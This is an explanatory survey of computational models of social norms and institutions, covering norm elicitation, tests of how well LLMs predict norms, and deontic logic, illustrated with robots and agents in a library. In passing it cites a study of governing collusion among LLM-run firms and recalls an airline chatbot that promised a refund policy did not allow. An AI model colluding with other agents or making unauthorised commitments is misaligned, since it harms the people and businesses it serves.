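# Computational models of social norms and institutions in societies of humans, software agents and robots

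## Norms, institutions and values as a designer needs them

Computational models of social norms and institutions use logic, mathematics or program code to describe the rules a group lives by. Researchers build them so that software agents and robots can follow those rules, detect when somebody breaks them and, in some designs, help change them. The work draws on sociology, philosophy and law as well as computer science. It began in the 1990s with small programs whose designers wrote every line, and it now also covers LLM agents, which use a large language model to make decisions. A mixed society is a group in which humans and artificial agents act and affect one another.

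In a university library during exam week, staff run the desk, an LLM agent takes bookings for study rooms, and a wheeled robot reshelves books. A student asks the agent for the same room from nine to nine on six consecutive days, gets it, and leaves it empty half the time. The written rules set no limit on bookings because no librarian would have agreed to such a request. The robot reshelves four open books from an unoccupied table. Their reader had gone for coffee and left a coat on the chair, which everyone else in the building understands as a sign that the reader will return. Both machines did what their programs specify, but the programs lacked the unwritten rules that regular library users demand of one another.

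The parts of this scene exist. Robots collected returned books, shelved them and searched for misplaced ones at a contest in Beijing in August 2026, according to Ecns.cn's *Robots compete at library-themed event in Beijing* (2026). Judges took off points for a dropped book, a spine label facing the wrong way or a book not fully in the shelf, as Beijing Daily's *图书整理员的活儿，机器人全包了！* (2026) reports. The scoring was based on a librarian's working rules, none of which concerns a reader. Carnegie Mellon University's library has a reference agent, ScottAI, which told a user in February 2026 that the library offered audiobook streaming. CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) traces the error to a 2019 news item and reports that the agent repeated it when the user objected. Current sources would correct this factual mistake, but they would not have helped the booking agent in exam week.

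### Norm, convention, preference, value, law, institution

| Term | Meaning | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | A rule of conduct in a community and context that members demand of one another and mostly follow | Leave a seat alone while a coat is on it |
| Convention | A regularity people keep to because others do | Calling the basement reading room "the Pit" |
| Preference | What one member would rather have | A student likes the desk by the window |
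| Value | An ideal that many different actions can serve | Fair access to rooms |
| Law | A rule that a state makes, changes and enforces | Copyright limits on scanning |
| Institution | A set of roles, actions, objects and norms that together define a social situation | A loan |

The distinction between a norm and a mere regularity causes the most trouble, because both look the same on camera. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a regularity, since most people do it and would continue if their neighbours stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which following a norm depends on believing both that others will follow it and that others think one ought to. A convention can depend on the first belief alone, and nobody scolds the last person to say "the Pit". A norm can also influence people when nobody is seen doing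 what it prescribes. The encyclopedia cites a study of the Ik, starving hunters who went out alone so that they would not have to share what they caught.

The computer scientist Tennenholtz (1998) classifies rules by how much choice they leave. In this scheme, a convention sets one joint action for everyone, such as keeping to the right, while a social law forbids some actions and allows any of the rest.

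Beliefs about other people's beliefs are hard to use as evidence of a norm when the members of a community are LLM agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) therefore defines a norm by behaviour alone, as a regularity that the community maintains and that could have been different in a similar community. A community maintains a regularity if its members can affect one another, act as if something were at stake for them, and can raise or lower that stake for one another by reward or punishment. The maintenance condition excludes animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape. The requirement that alternatives exist excludes the race for speed among high-frequency trading firms, where rivals punish any firm that falls behind but the only possible outcome is the highest speed that technology allows. Sharecropping meets all the conditions. A survey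 of more than 300 villages in India found that people in the same village nearly all divided the harvest on the same terms, while villages with similar soil and rainfall used different ones.

These conditions suit a group whose members nobody can usefully question, but they exclude too much for the library. Every library may well have converged on a rule against colliding with readers. That rule would then fail the condition about alternatives, yet the robot would still have to follow it.

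Values explain what a norm is for, which matters when circumstances change. De Vos, Fornara and colleagues give an example in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a seminar held in the summer of 2025. Two researchers, one from Utrecht and one from São Paulo, plan to share a taxi to a meeting in Germany on a Sunday evening. Utrecht's university requires train travel to any city less than 700 km away (a norm) for the sake of sustainability (a value). The researcher from São Paulo likes one airline because of its upgrades (a preference). Then the train runs late, and the taxi firm closes at eight. An agent that stores only the rule about trains has no basis for judging whether a flight has become excusable. The report sketches a better agent, which rejects the flight and phones the taxi firm to renegotiate the pick-up.

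Two of the participants, Julian Padget and Harko Verhagen, thought for many years that norms were the right technology for capturing what people require of a system. They now find norms precise but "brittle, hard to write" and even harder to maintain, and they use values to guide how they write them.

Laws and official rules are easier to change deliberately than social norms. A library committee can vote to shorten the loan period, but nobody can vote away the norm about leaving a coat on a chair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no simple way to modify a social norm on purpose.

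### Duties, roles and counts-as rules

An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one and a permission allows one. Obligations and prohibitions also vary in deontic force, from a mild suggestion to a strict ban. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) observe in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* that a programmer can represent obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but a permission to use a resource constrains nothing. The library still needs permissions, at least to let staff into stacks that are closed to everyone else.

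Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) worked through the library regulations of Imperial College and argued that some form of this logic is necessary whenever a system has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is. For example, an overdue book ought to be on the shelf but is not, and a program needs both facts before it can send a reminder.

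Most norms attach to a role, a position such as borrower or librarian, and apply to a person or machine only when they hold that role. If the booking agent takes over the room desk, it also takes on the desk's duties. Some roles carry power over the norms themselves. Boella and colleagues give the examples of legislators, who make norms, and police, who enforce them.

Other rules define what an action or object counts as, rather than directing anybody to do something. In a library, holding a card against a reader counts as borrowing a book, and the borrower then has a duty to return it. The philosopher John Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, writes such counts-as rules in the form "X counts as Y in context C". A twenty-dollar bill buys things because people collectively accept it as money, not because of anything in the paper itself. The new status brings rights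 and duties, which machines can create without any record that they have done so. De Vos and colleagues recall Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could apply for a refund when company policy did not allow it. They ask whether a language model can recognise that a sentence it produces amounts to a commitment.

Philosophers dispute whether counts-as rules are a separate kind of rule. In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala (2014) try to unify three accounts of institutions: as equilibria, meaning patterns that nobody gains by deviating from on their own; as rules that regulate conduct; and as counts-as rules. They hold that counts-as rules reduce to regulating ones. On this view, property in land consists of two instructions: use the plot if you occupied it first, and keep off it if the other person did. Searle replies that an owner is not required to use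 the land, and that the two instructions contain no right. The word "right" appears only in Hindriks and Guala's summary of them. Searle adds that an equilibrium cannot explain why a promise binds the person who made it even if most other people break theirs. By Searle's reasoning, driving on the right is not an institution either, because it regulates driving without creating a new status such as ownership.

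Recording statuses is useful in software whichever side of this argument is right. A booking system that records "Ana holds room 4" can derive who may enter, cancel, lend the room to a friend or complain. A system that contains only the instruction to let Ana in at nine needs another instruction for each of the other actions.

### Regimentation and enforcement

Regimentation means building a system so that nobody can carry out the forbidden action, as with a study-room door that opens only for the person who booked the room. Enforcement means leaving the action possible, monitoring for it and responding with a sanction. In the study-room example, anyone could walk in, but a porter would turn out people without a booking. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) define a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to breaking or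 keeping a norm, so rewards also count as sanctions. They point out that a sanction may come from a central authority, from other members or from the agent itself.

*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible; a lock cannot stop a reader from talking, for example. Regimentation also leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as the driver in *Governing Governance* (2017) who needs to speed in an emergency. Enforcement requires someone to detect violations, and each rule needs another rule for when it is broken. In an example from the same work, a passenger who boards a train without a ticket owes a fine, and a guard should remove any passenger who refuses to pay.

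People respond to the device used to enforce a rule as well as to the rule itself. De Vos and colleagues mention smokers who take the batteries out of smoke detectors, and drivers who ignore speed signs outside a school until there is a speed bump. A designer could sensibly build a speed limit near people into the library robot, and leave the norm about the coat on the chair to complaints and corrections.

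### People, robots and LLM agents as members

A designer cannot reprogram people. The system also has no direct access to the rewards people pursue, so it has to infer what they want from what they say and do, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

Robots run the programs their makers give them, as far as their bodies allow. At the Beijing contest, a two-legged robot had trouble picking up books that lay flat on a table, even though its team was steering it by remote control, which halved the points for a task. It dropped one book, then picked up another by grasping it with one hand and steadying it with the other. A robot with grippers first pushed each book partly over the table's edge, and another robot used suction cups. The robots needed three different movements to meet the same obligation, which was to pick up the books without dropping them. *On social laws for artificial agent societies*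 (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) points out that any law assumes abilities in those it binds. For example, a ban on dumping garbage in public places assumes that they can identify garbage and public places.

LLM agents come with norms absorbed from training text that nobody selected for this library. Anagnou and Salge distinguish the stakes that an experimenter writes into a prompt from "emulated" stakes that a model inherits through training. They argue that most current research either gives agents their stakes or tests for human-like abilities, so it cannot show what the models bring with them. A working group at the 2025 seminar wrote that agent systems built on language models show no social awareness at all. That describes the software around the models better than the models themselves. Mainstream frameworks had no explicit representation of norms or commitments, but Anagnou and Salge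 cite studies in which language models detect norm violations at human level.

### From social laws to LLM agents

At Stanford in the early 1990s, Shoham and Tennenholtz considered a planned university building with a hundred or so mobile robots in it, each programmed by a different member of the department. Nobody could expect one person to program them all, and robots that negotiated every encounter might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law, fixed in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. Every programmer obeys the law and assumes that the others will too. That assumption is fair among colleagues in one department, but not among strangers.

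Research on normative multi-agent systems, which took shape as a field around a symposium in April 2005, drops that assumption. Boella and colleagues define these systems as ones in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and which specify how and to what extent agents can modify those norms. Designers therefore have to plan for violations. Related work produced languages for writing norms, agents that weigh obligations against desires, and electronic institutions, which are software environments that run an interaction by explicit rules.

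Research on language models revived these ideas in 2025 and 2026. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the logical rules of classic systems with the natural-language principles that now guide LLM agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) explicitly bases its governance framework on two decades of normative multi-agent research. A second paper, *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (2026), applies the approach to simulated firms run by language models. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) cites the introduction by Boella and colleagues alongside benchmarks of attacks on LLM agents.

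The older field's vocabulary carries over to language models more easily than its results do. Anagnou and Salge point out that the field usually counts a norm as having emerged once a preset share of the population, anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent, adopts a behaviour through a mechanism that the experimenter specified. That is reasonable for agents the experimenter built, but in a language model the mechanism may be unknown. Similarly, a guarantee proved for programs that obey a rule does not extend to a model that reads the rule as an English sentence.

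### A shared model and the work ahead

Research on learning agents often models a setting as a Markov game. Several agents act, in turn or together, each act changes a shared state, and each agent receives its own reward. The present state and the actions taken in it determine what happens next, or how likely each outcome is. In the library, the state would include where every book is and who is in which room. The robot's reward might count shelved books, while the designer does not know a student's reward. A record of how the state changes over a period such as an afternoon is called a trajectory. The model does not mark any act as borrowing or as forbidden, so the designer has to add that through counts-as rules, limits on the available actions, or sanctions that alter the rewards.

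The designer first finds out which norms readers and staff hold, then writes them in a form a machine can reason with and ties them to the values they serve. The designer must also define the institution and link it to actual cards, rooms and robots. Someone has to run it by deciding who gets in, watching what members do and responding to breaches. Newcomers must learn the norms, whether from instruction and correction or from observing which acts are punished. Trials with people show how the mixed group behaves in practice. Members also need a way to make and change the rules.

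## Finding out which norms a community holds

A designer who wants the booking agent and the shelving robot to follow the library's norms needs a list of them, but nobody at the library has one. The staff know the written rules, and the regular readers know the unwritten ones, though few of them have ever had to put those into words.

The designer first has to decide what an entry on the list should contain. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a norm, meaning a rule that members both demand of one another and mostly follow, as a tuple, an ordered list of five items:

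N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the deontic force, which in one proposal runs from −1 for the strictest prohibition through 0 for a permission to +1 for the strictest requirement. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community obeys the norm. In the example of the coat on the chair, S is the library's regular readers, C is a table with a coat beside it, A is clearing the table, D_f might be −0.8 and P might be 0.95. These two values are invented, and the real ones are hard to find.

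The separate entry for force keeps habits off the list, since a habit can have a high P but a D_f of about 0.

### Asking people

Malle and colleagues ran two studies to find out which norms a place brings to mind. In the first, 80 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw four pictures from a set of eight that included a library, a restaurant, a beach, a boardroom and a cave. Participants had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here", depending on the condition they were in. Two assistants then merged variants such as "read" and "read a book".

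People typed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per picture on average, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions (required actions). On average, 77 per cent of participants typed the most common prescription for a scene, but fewer than a quarter typed the tenth most common. Malle and colleagues regard these figures as low estimates, because people typing under time pressure leave out many norms that they would accept if they saw them.

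The second study tested that. A hundred people looked at four of the scenes and pressed a key to say whether each of 14 actions was required there (or, in the other condition, prohibited). Seven of the actions were the scene's own top seven from the first study, and the other seven came from the lists for other scenes.

| | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ten norms found in one context only (first study) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 37 of 80 (46%) |
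| "Yes" to norms from the scene's own list | 92–93% | 77–82% |
| "Yes" to norms from other scenes' lists | 48–52% | 70–72% |
| Time to say "yes" to the scene's own norms | about 1.1 seconds | about 1.4–1.5 seconds |

People agreed much more when they only had to recognise a norm. They also recognised prescriptions that belonged to a scene faster than prescriptions from elsewhere, but there was no such difference for prohibitions.

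Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions for any context it enters, because people will immediately think of them and hold the robot to them. In the library, the designer would need separate lists of prescriptions for the reading room, the café and the issue desk, since most of one list would not fit the others. More than half of the top prohibitions recurred in other scenes, so the designer could store many prohibitions once for the whole building.

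Collecting prohibitions takes more care, however. People volunteer fewer of them, and in the second study they said "yes" to about 70 per cent of the prohibitions borrowed from other scenes. They may have been right, since an action banned in a boardroom could well be unwelcome in a restaurant. But a designer who only asks yes-or-no questions will end up with a long list of bans that people did not have in mind. Watching a community that keeps its rules also helps little, because an observer seldom sees anyone break them. Complaints and staff manuals are better sources. For a robot that assists nurses, Malle and colleagues would also consult training materials and interview the people concerned. They call the result a Starting Norm Base and expect users to correct it later, in a game where the robot proposes actions and people respond.

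Two items in the tuple, prevalence and deontic force, remain poorly measured. Malle and colleagues measure prevalence by the share of people who say a norm applies, but this measures agreement about the norm, and nobody counted how many people in a real library obey it. For deontic force, they report separate work in which people largely agreed on how to order a set of words, with those for prohibitions running from "frowned upon" through "unacceptable" to "forbidden". A designer could ask readers to choose one of these words for each action, which is easier than asking for a number between −1 and 1.

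The question should also specify when a machine is acting, because library users who would let a librarian tidy their table may not let a robot do it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used a method from the economists Krupka and Weber to elicit norms for the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept. Participants thought an equal split was the most appropriate choice whether a person or a language model was dividing the money, but overall they rated the model's choices as less appropriate than a person's.

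### Inferring norms from behaviour

Some norms concern split-second adjustments that people would struggle to describe, such as who goes first when a reader and a book trolley reach a narrow aisle together. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such norms from recorded behaviour.

One study turned a road crossing into a computer game. One player controls a pedestrian and another a vehicle, on straight paths that meet at right angles. The players can only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 are gone. The first to cross gains 50. A collision leaves the vehicle with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. Ninety-six adults played in groups of three, with a program as a hidden fourth player, and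 completed 3,456 rounds between humans. Each round took about six seconds.

Yang and colleagues sorted the rounds by the players' combined score and looked for what distinguished good rounds from poor ones and crashes. They found three features, which they describe as principles underlying human social norms.

Outcome predictability concerns how early it becomes clear who will go first. A neural network trained on the recorded rounds takes the last second of movement and assigns a probability to each of three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first, or collision. Uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

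h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

h is about 1.58 bits if all three outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.57 bits if one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. Yang and colleagues add up h over the whole round and put the boundary between the best rounds and the next group at a total of 5.27.

Value alignment uses social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much weight a person gives to somebody else's payoff compared with his or her own. (This is narrower than a value in the sense of an ideal such as fairness.) The measure is an angle:

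θ = arctan(r_other / r_self)

Here r_other rises with the other player's average speed so far. r_self rises with the player's own average speed and with how far the player's current speed exceeds the human average. An angle near 0° means selfish play, and one near 90° means yielding. In good rounds the two players' angles soon add up to about 90°, which Yang and colleagues interpret as one player claiming priority while the other yields.

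The algebra suggests that the measure tracks the players' current speeds, and that any claim about their values is an inference from those speeds. If both players' speeds are on a common scale, their average speeds cancel when the two angles are combined. The sum is then exactly 90° whenever one player is currently as far above the typical speed as the other is below it. It is also 90° when both approach the crossing at exactly the typical speed, even though they have not agreed on anything.

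Advantage awareness means that the player with the better start goes first. Yang and colleagues varied the starting positions and speeds and counted how often the vehicle passed first in each case. Who passed first changed with who had the advantage. Vehicles also tended to go first from an even start, which Yang and colleagues attributed to the vehicles' smaller collision penalty.

Language models are too slow to play a six-second round live, so the first test used 6,924 moments from the recordings. At each moment, a model controlled one player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movement continued unchanged. The prediction network then estimated the chances of a collision and of passing first. Given only the rules and the scoring, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick had a higher risk of collision than the human players without passing first more often.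 Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite passed first more often but also had a higher risk of collision. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than the human players but gave way too often.

Asking the models to predict the opponent's next move did not significantly improve their results, and a prompt that stressed the fear of collisions made them overly cautious. Yang and colleagues then put the three principles into the prompt. With this prompt, the first three models had a lower collision risk than people and passed first about as often. Doubao passed first more often than people did, with no extra collision risk, and GPT-5.4-Mini lost less assertiveness than it had under the other prompts.

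For a live test, Yang and colleagues trained small, fast networks to imitate DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt. Twenty-four new participants played against these networks, believing they were playing one another. The network with the three principles reached a combined score nearly four times that of the baseline and 43 per cent above that of human pairs in the earlier experiment. Participants also scored more with it than with any other version.

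The comparison with the baseline overstates the benefit of the principles. The combined score with the principles was only 12 per cent higher than that of the network imitating the collision-averse prompt. By the same figures, the collision-averse version beat human pairs by more than a quarter. Most of the fourfold gain therefore seems to come from avoiding collisions, which a single sentence about fear of collisions also achieves. The prompt with the principles also gave the model a running readout of entropy and angles that the other prompts lacked, so the test cannot separate the effect of knowing a norm from that of having more information.

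Yang and colleagues make a stronger case for stating principles explicitly instead of having a machine copy people. Networks trained directly on human decisions all scored below the one with the principles. Those trained on only the best rounds did worse than those trained on all rounds, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the lack of examples of a player recovering from a bad start.

It is less clear that the principles are norms. They are patterns in high-scoring play, and players could not demand anything of one another. They could not wave, swerve, make eye contact or complain afterwards, and their pay depended on how they ranked against one another. A pedestrian who gave way may only have been avoiding losing 150 points. The scoring also built in the finding that pedestrians should be the more careful party. At a marked crossing on a real street, the usual rule is that the driver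 yields, partly because the pedestrian has more to lose. A car that learned from this game to press ahead would have learned the game's penalties rather than a norm. To show that players held a norm, the experimenters would have had to ask them whether their partner had behaved badly, or observe how they treated a partner who had.

### Asking a language model

Both procedures take time and participants. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) proposed the shortcut of prompting a general-purpose language model for the norms it has absorbed from text. They expected generic norms to fail in systems tied to a particular domain or culture. Later results support using the shortcut to find the norms of the average American, but in most other cases they support the expectation that it will fail.

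Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They used data in which 555 people in the United States had each rated how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the actual averages than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each more accurate than at least 96 per cent of the participants.

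The comparison between the models and people was slightly unfair, because the models had to predict the average opinion while the people gave their own. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), 320 people also had to estimate American norms, and the six models tested still clearly beat the average person.

However, the models make similar mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models interpreted this as reading a private book, while people thought of hymns and scripture. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, although it is about the most considerate way to talk there. Averaging several models therefore improves the estimates little. People make larger errors, but their errors differ and largely cancel out in an average.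 The best results in the 2026 paper came from combining people with models. A designer could therefore expect to improve a model's estimates more by adding a small panel of readers than by adding a second model.

Accuracy drops sharply when language models have to predict how societies differ. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings. The models' predictions varied less than half as much between societies as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their correlations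 with the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, while sampling noise in the survey limited the highest achievable correlation to about 0.90.

GPT-5 did fairly well on kissing (0.62) and flirting (0.58), perhaps because people write about how cultures differ on them. It did badly on using a mobile phone (0.12), reading a newspaper (0.11) and talking (0.07), the behaviours most relevant to a library. Prompts in the local language helped a little. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where respondents had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. A designer who leaves Algiers out of the prompt for a library system there will therefore probably get the norms the model attributes to the United States.

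*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

A model that knows how a community rates an action may still fail to use that knowledge in a task. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested models on ambiguous requests that a norm can settle. For example, if there is one clean mug among dirty ones, someone serving drinks who asks for "the mug" means the clean one, while someone cleaning up means a dirty one. Given only a description of the scene, GPT-4.1 chose the expected object 57 per cent of the time. When they added a formal description of the scene and a list of the relevant norms, it reached 99.6 per cent, and the average over twelve models rose from 44 to 70.5 per cent. The gain came from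 the list, since adding the formal description alone made almost no difference.

The models were mostly small ones released in 2024 and 2025, so the low averages are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. The expected answers are also uncertain, which the percentages don't reflect. Abrams and colleagues generated 9,000 scenes from 51 that they had checked with people. Even in those 51, between 31 and 65 per cent of participants, depending on the norm, picked only the expected object. Some of the models' "errors" are answers that many people would give. Still, the jump to 99.6 per cent is a good reason to collect norms from people, because a model that fails to identify a norm by itself may follow it almost perfectly once somebody has written it down.

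Vision-language models, which take in images or video as well as text, have a similar weakness. *EgoNormia* (2025) tested them on first-person video. The models fell short of humans mainly in judging which norms were sensible in the scene and which should take priority. Giving them retrieved examples improved the results.

### Habits, narrow samples and norms nobody can state

A designer can use records and cameras to estimate how common a behaviour is, but not to learn whether members think it is required. If booking records show that students nearly always reserve study rooms in groups, an agent that learns from them may start turning away students who come alone, even though no library user has ever objected to them. To find out whether a behaviour is required, the designer can ask members what they would think of somebody who did otherwise, or look for disapproval when somebody does.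 Some learning agents also use such disapproval as a signal. Relying on questions alone can lead to the opposite mistake, because people can sincerely report a rule that hardly anybody keeps. A designer who has both kinds of evidence can limit the norms they enter to actions that people both demand and perform.

A language model is a doubtful substitute for asking people about their reactions to norm violations. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models with people on how onlookers feel when somebody breaks a norm. Open-source models overestimated how wrong the violations were and predicted too much disgust and anger. Most closed models were close to the human ratings of wrongness but predicted too much contempt from strangers and casual acquaintances. An agent that overestimates disapproval in this way would treat a mild norm as a strict one.

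Whom researchers ask matters as much as what they ask. Malle and colleagues surveyed online workers, who may never have visited the library in question. In the survey of 90 societies, students made up 70 per cent of the average sample and the mean age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues checked whether this explained the models' poor performance and found that the students' averages had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the full samples. This is weak reassurance, because the full samples consisted mostly of students. More convincingly, they also found that asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its predictions.

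*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found that people's judgments varied within a country, so a single national label is misleading, and even a perfect national average may not describe the people in the library. Judgments depended more on the country and the situation than on the age or gender of the people involved. For the library, asking the same readers about both an ordinary Tuesday and exam week would therefore be more useful than balancing the sample by age but leaving the occasion vague. A sample taken at the desk at noon will also miss the night cleaners and the people who have stopped coming because of the noise.

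The 60-second typing task would miss implicit norms almost by definition, however well the designer chooses the sample. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes these norms, which nobody can state precisely as a single standard, from explicit norms, which people state as rules. People still agree on which acts fit an implicit norm and which break it, but they may be unaware of why they comply.

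The recognition task is more promising because people judge a specific case. Readers who cannot say how long a coat reserves a seat can look at a picture of a coat, an open book and a cold cup of coffee, and say whether the robot may clear the table. The designer can then replace the coat with a scarf, or the book with a single pencil, and see where the answers change. The robot can use these judged examples even if no reader can write the rule.

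## Writing norms in a form a machine can reason with

A tuple is enough to store a norm, but a program also has to draw conclusions from it, such as whether the robot may beep now or what a reader who has broken the norm should do next. Researchers have developed several notations for this, each for a different use. The norm "keep quiet in the library unless there is an emergency" is short enough to write in all of them.

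### Deontic logic

The best-known system of deontic logic adds a single operator, O, to ordinary logic. Op means "it is obligatory that p", and other notions are defined from it (*Deontic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). An action is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (O¬p), and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory (¬O¬p).

Logicians interpret these formulas using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things could be. A world is acceptable relative to ours if everything that is obligatory here happens there. O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and p is permitted if it holds in at least one. The system assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world, so p and not-p can never both be obligatory, because both would have to hold in that world.

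If q stands for "the reader keeps quiet" and e for "there is an emergency", the library norm becomes:

¬e → O q

A program can hold both O q (readers ought to be quiet) and ¬q (they are not quiet) while a reader is talking, just as it can record that a book ought to be back on the shelf but is not. The formula implies nothing about emergencies. Most people would take "unless" to mean that shouting is allowed in an emergency, and a designer who wants that meaning has to add a second formula, e → ¬O q.

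The formula also omits how strict the norm is, what happens to people who break it, and whose duty it is. The last omission matters a great deal for a robot. Some logicians add an operator for agency, which can be written R n for "the robot brings it about that n". Let n stand for noise. Then O¬R n obliges the robot not to make noise, while O R¬n obliges it to bring about silence, which would include silencing everybody else, and the library's readers would not put up with that. The English sentence "the robot must keep the library quiet" fits both formulas.

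### Duties that follow a broken duty

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once somebody has done something wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library rule that you must pay a fine if you do not return the books by the due date. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that show why such duties are hard to write down.

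| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | O g |
| It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming | O(g → t) |
| If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬g → O¬t |
| Jones does not go | ¬g |

In English the four sentences are consistent and none of them follows from the others, but the formulas contradict one another. In every acceptable world, Jones goes, and he tells his neighbours if he goes. He therefore tells them in every acceptable world, which gives O t. But Jones does not in fact go, so the third formula gives O¬t. The system does not allow both O t and O¬t. Since anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, a program that reasoned this way could derive any duty.

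Moving the operators does not help. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O g, because Jones goes in every acceptable world and any claim about what happens "if he does not go" is trivially true there. Writing the second sentence as g → O t makes it redundant too, because it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home.

The library norm has this problem once it includes a rule for noisy readers. Readers who have been talking ought to apologise to their neighbours, and readers who have kept quiet ought not to disturb anyone by apologising.

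One of the most popular repairs is a two-place operator. O(q/p) means "given p, q is obligatory", and it is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. Jones's duty to say nothing, O(¬t/¬g), applies only to worlds where he stays at home, so it does not conflict with what he should do in worlds where he goes. The library norm becomes O(q/¬e).

A program still has to get from conditional duties to plain ones that it can act on, and there are two ways to do this:

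- Factual detachment: if p is true and O(q/p), conclude O q.
- Deontic detachment: if p is obligatory and O(q/p), conclude O q.

Using both rules without limits brings the contradiction back. Using only the factual rule causes trouble in a case that James Forrester published in 1984, in which Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her. If Doe is in fact going to kill her, the rule gives him a duty to do so gently, although he could still leave her alone. Using only the deontic rule leaves the duty to apologise with no effect, because that duty applies only to people who have already done wrong.

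A common compromise applies the factual rule only when p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This suits software well because a log of past events is a good record of what is settled. The duty to apologise would begin only once the reader has talked, even if they had decided to much earlier.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) instead separated ideal duties from actual ones. If you have decided to break a promise, you ideally ought to keep it, but you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it too easy to get rid of a duty. You can still change your mind, so the duty to keep the promise should continue to guide what you do. Several other repairs avoid the contradiction but imply that you ought both to keep your promise and to apologise for breaking it, a result logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

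Another family of repairs treats "if" statements as rules of thumb that further information can override. These rules handle exceptions well, but they can blur the difference between defeating a duty and violating it. In the library, an emergency defeats the duty to be quiet, so someone who shouts "fire" does nothing wrong. The duty still holds for a reader who takes a phone call, so that reader violates it. A monitoring program that treated the call as an exception would miss the violation and so would not request an apology.

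Researchers have not agreed on a system to replace the original one. A chapter also titled *Deontic Logic* calls the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer, since nobody treats the system as a standard any longer. According to *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), some researchers look for a special kind of inference for duties, while others think ordinary logic is enough once the formulas explicitly mention time, agency and intention. The settled-facts compromise supports the second group, since it solves the problem by using information about time.

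### Social laws

A social law removes actions from an agent's options, so it needs no logic of obligation. In the model of Shoham and Tennenholtz, a constraint is a pair consisting of an action and the condition under which the law forbids it. The library norm is:

⟨make noise, no emergency⟩

A social law is a set of such pairs, with at most one per action. An agent's plan is legal if it never chooses an action in a state where the law forbids it. To require an action, the designer forbids all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

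The law also changes what an agent can predict. A car turning left at a junction may hit another car, but if every driver obeys the traffic rules, it will complete the turn. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore make the possible results of an action depend on both the current state and the law in force. A stricter law makes results more predictable but leaves fewer actions to choose from.

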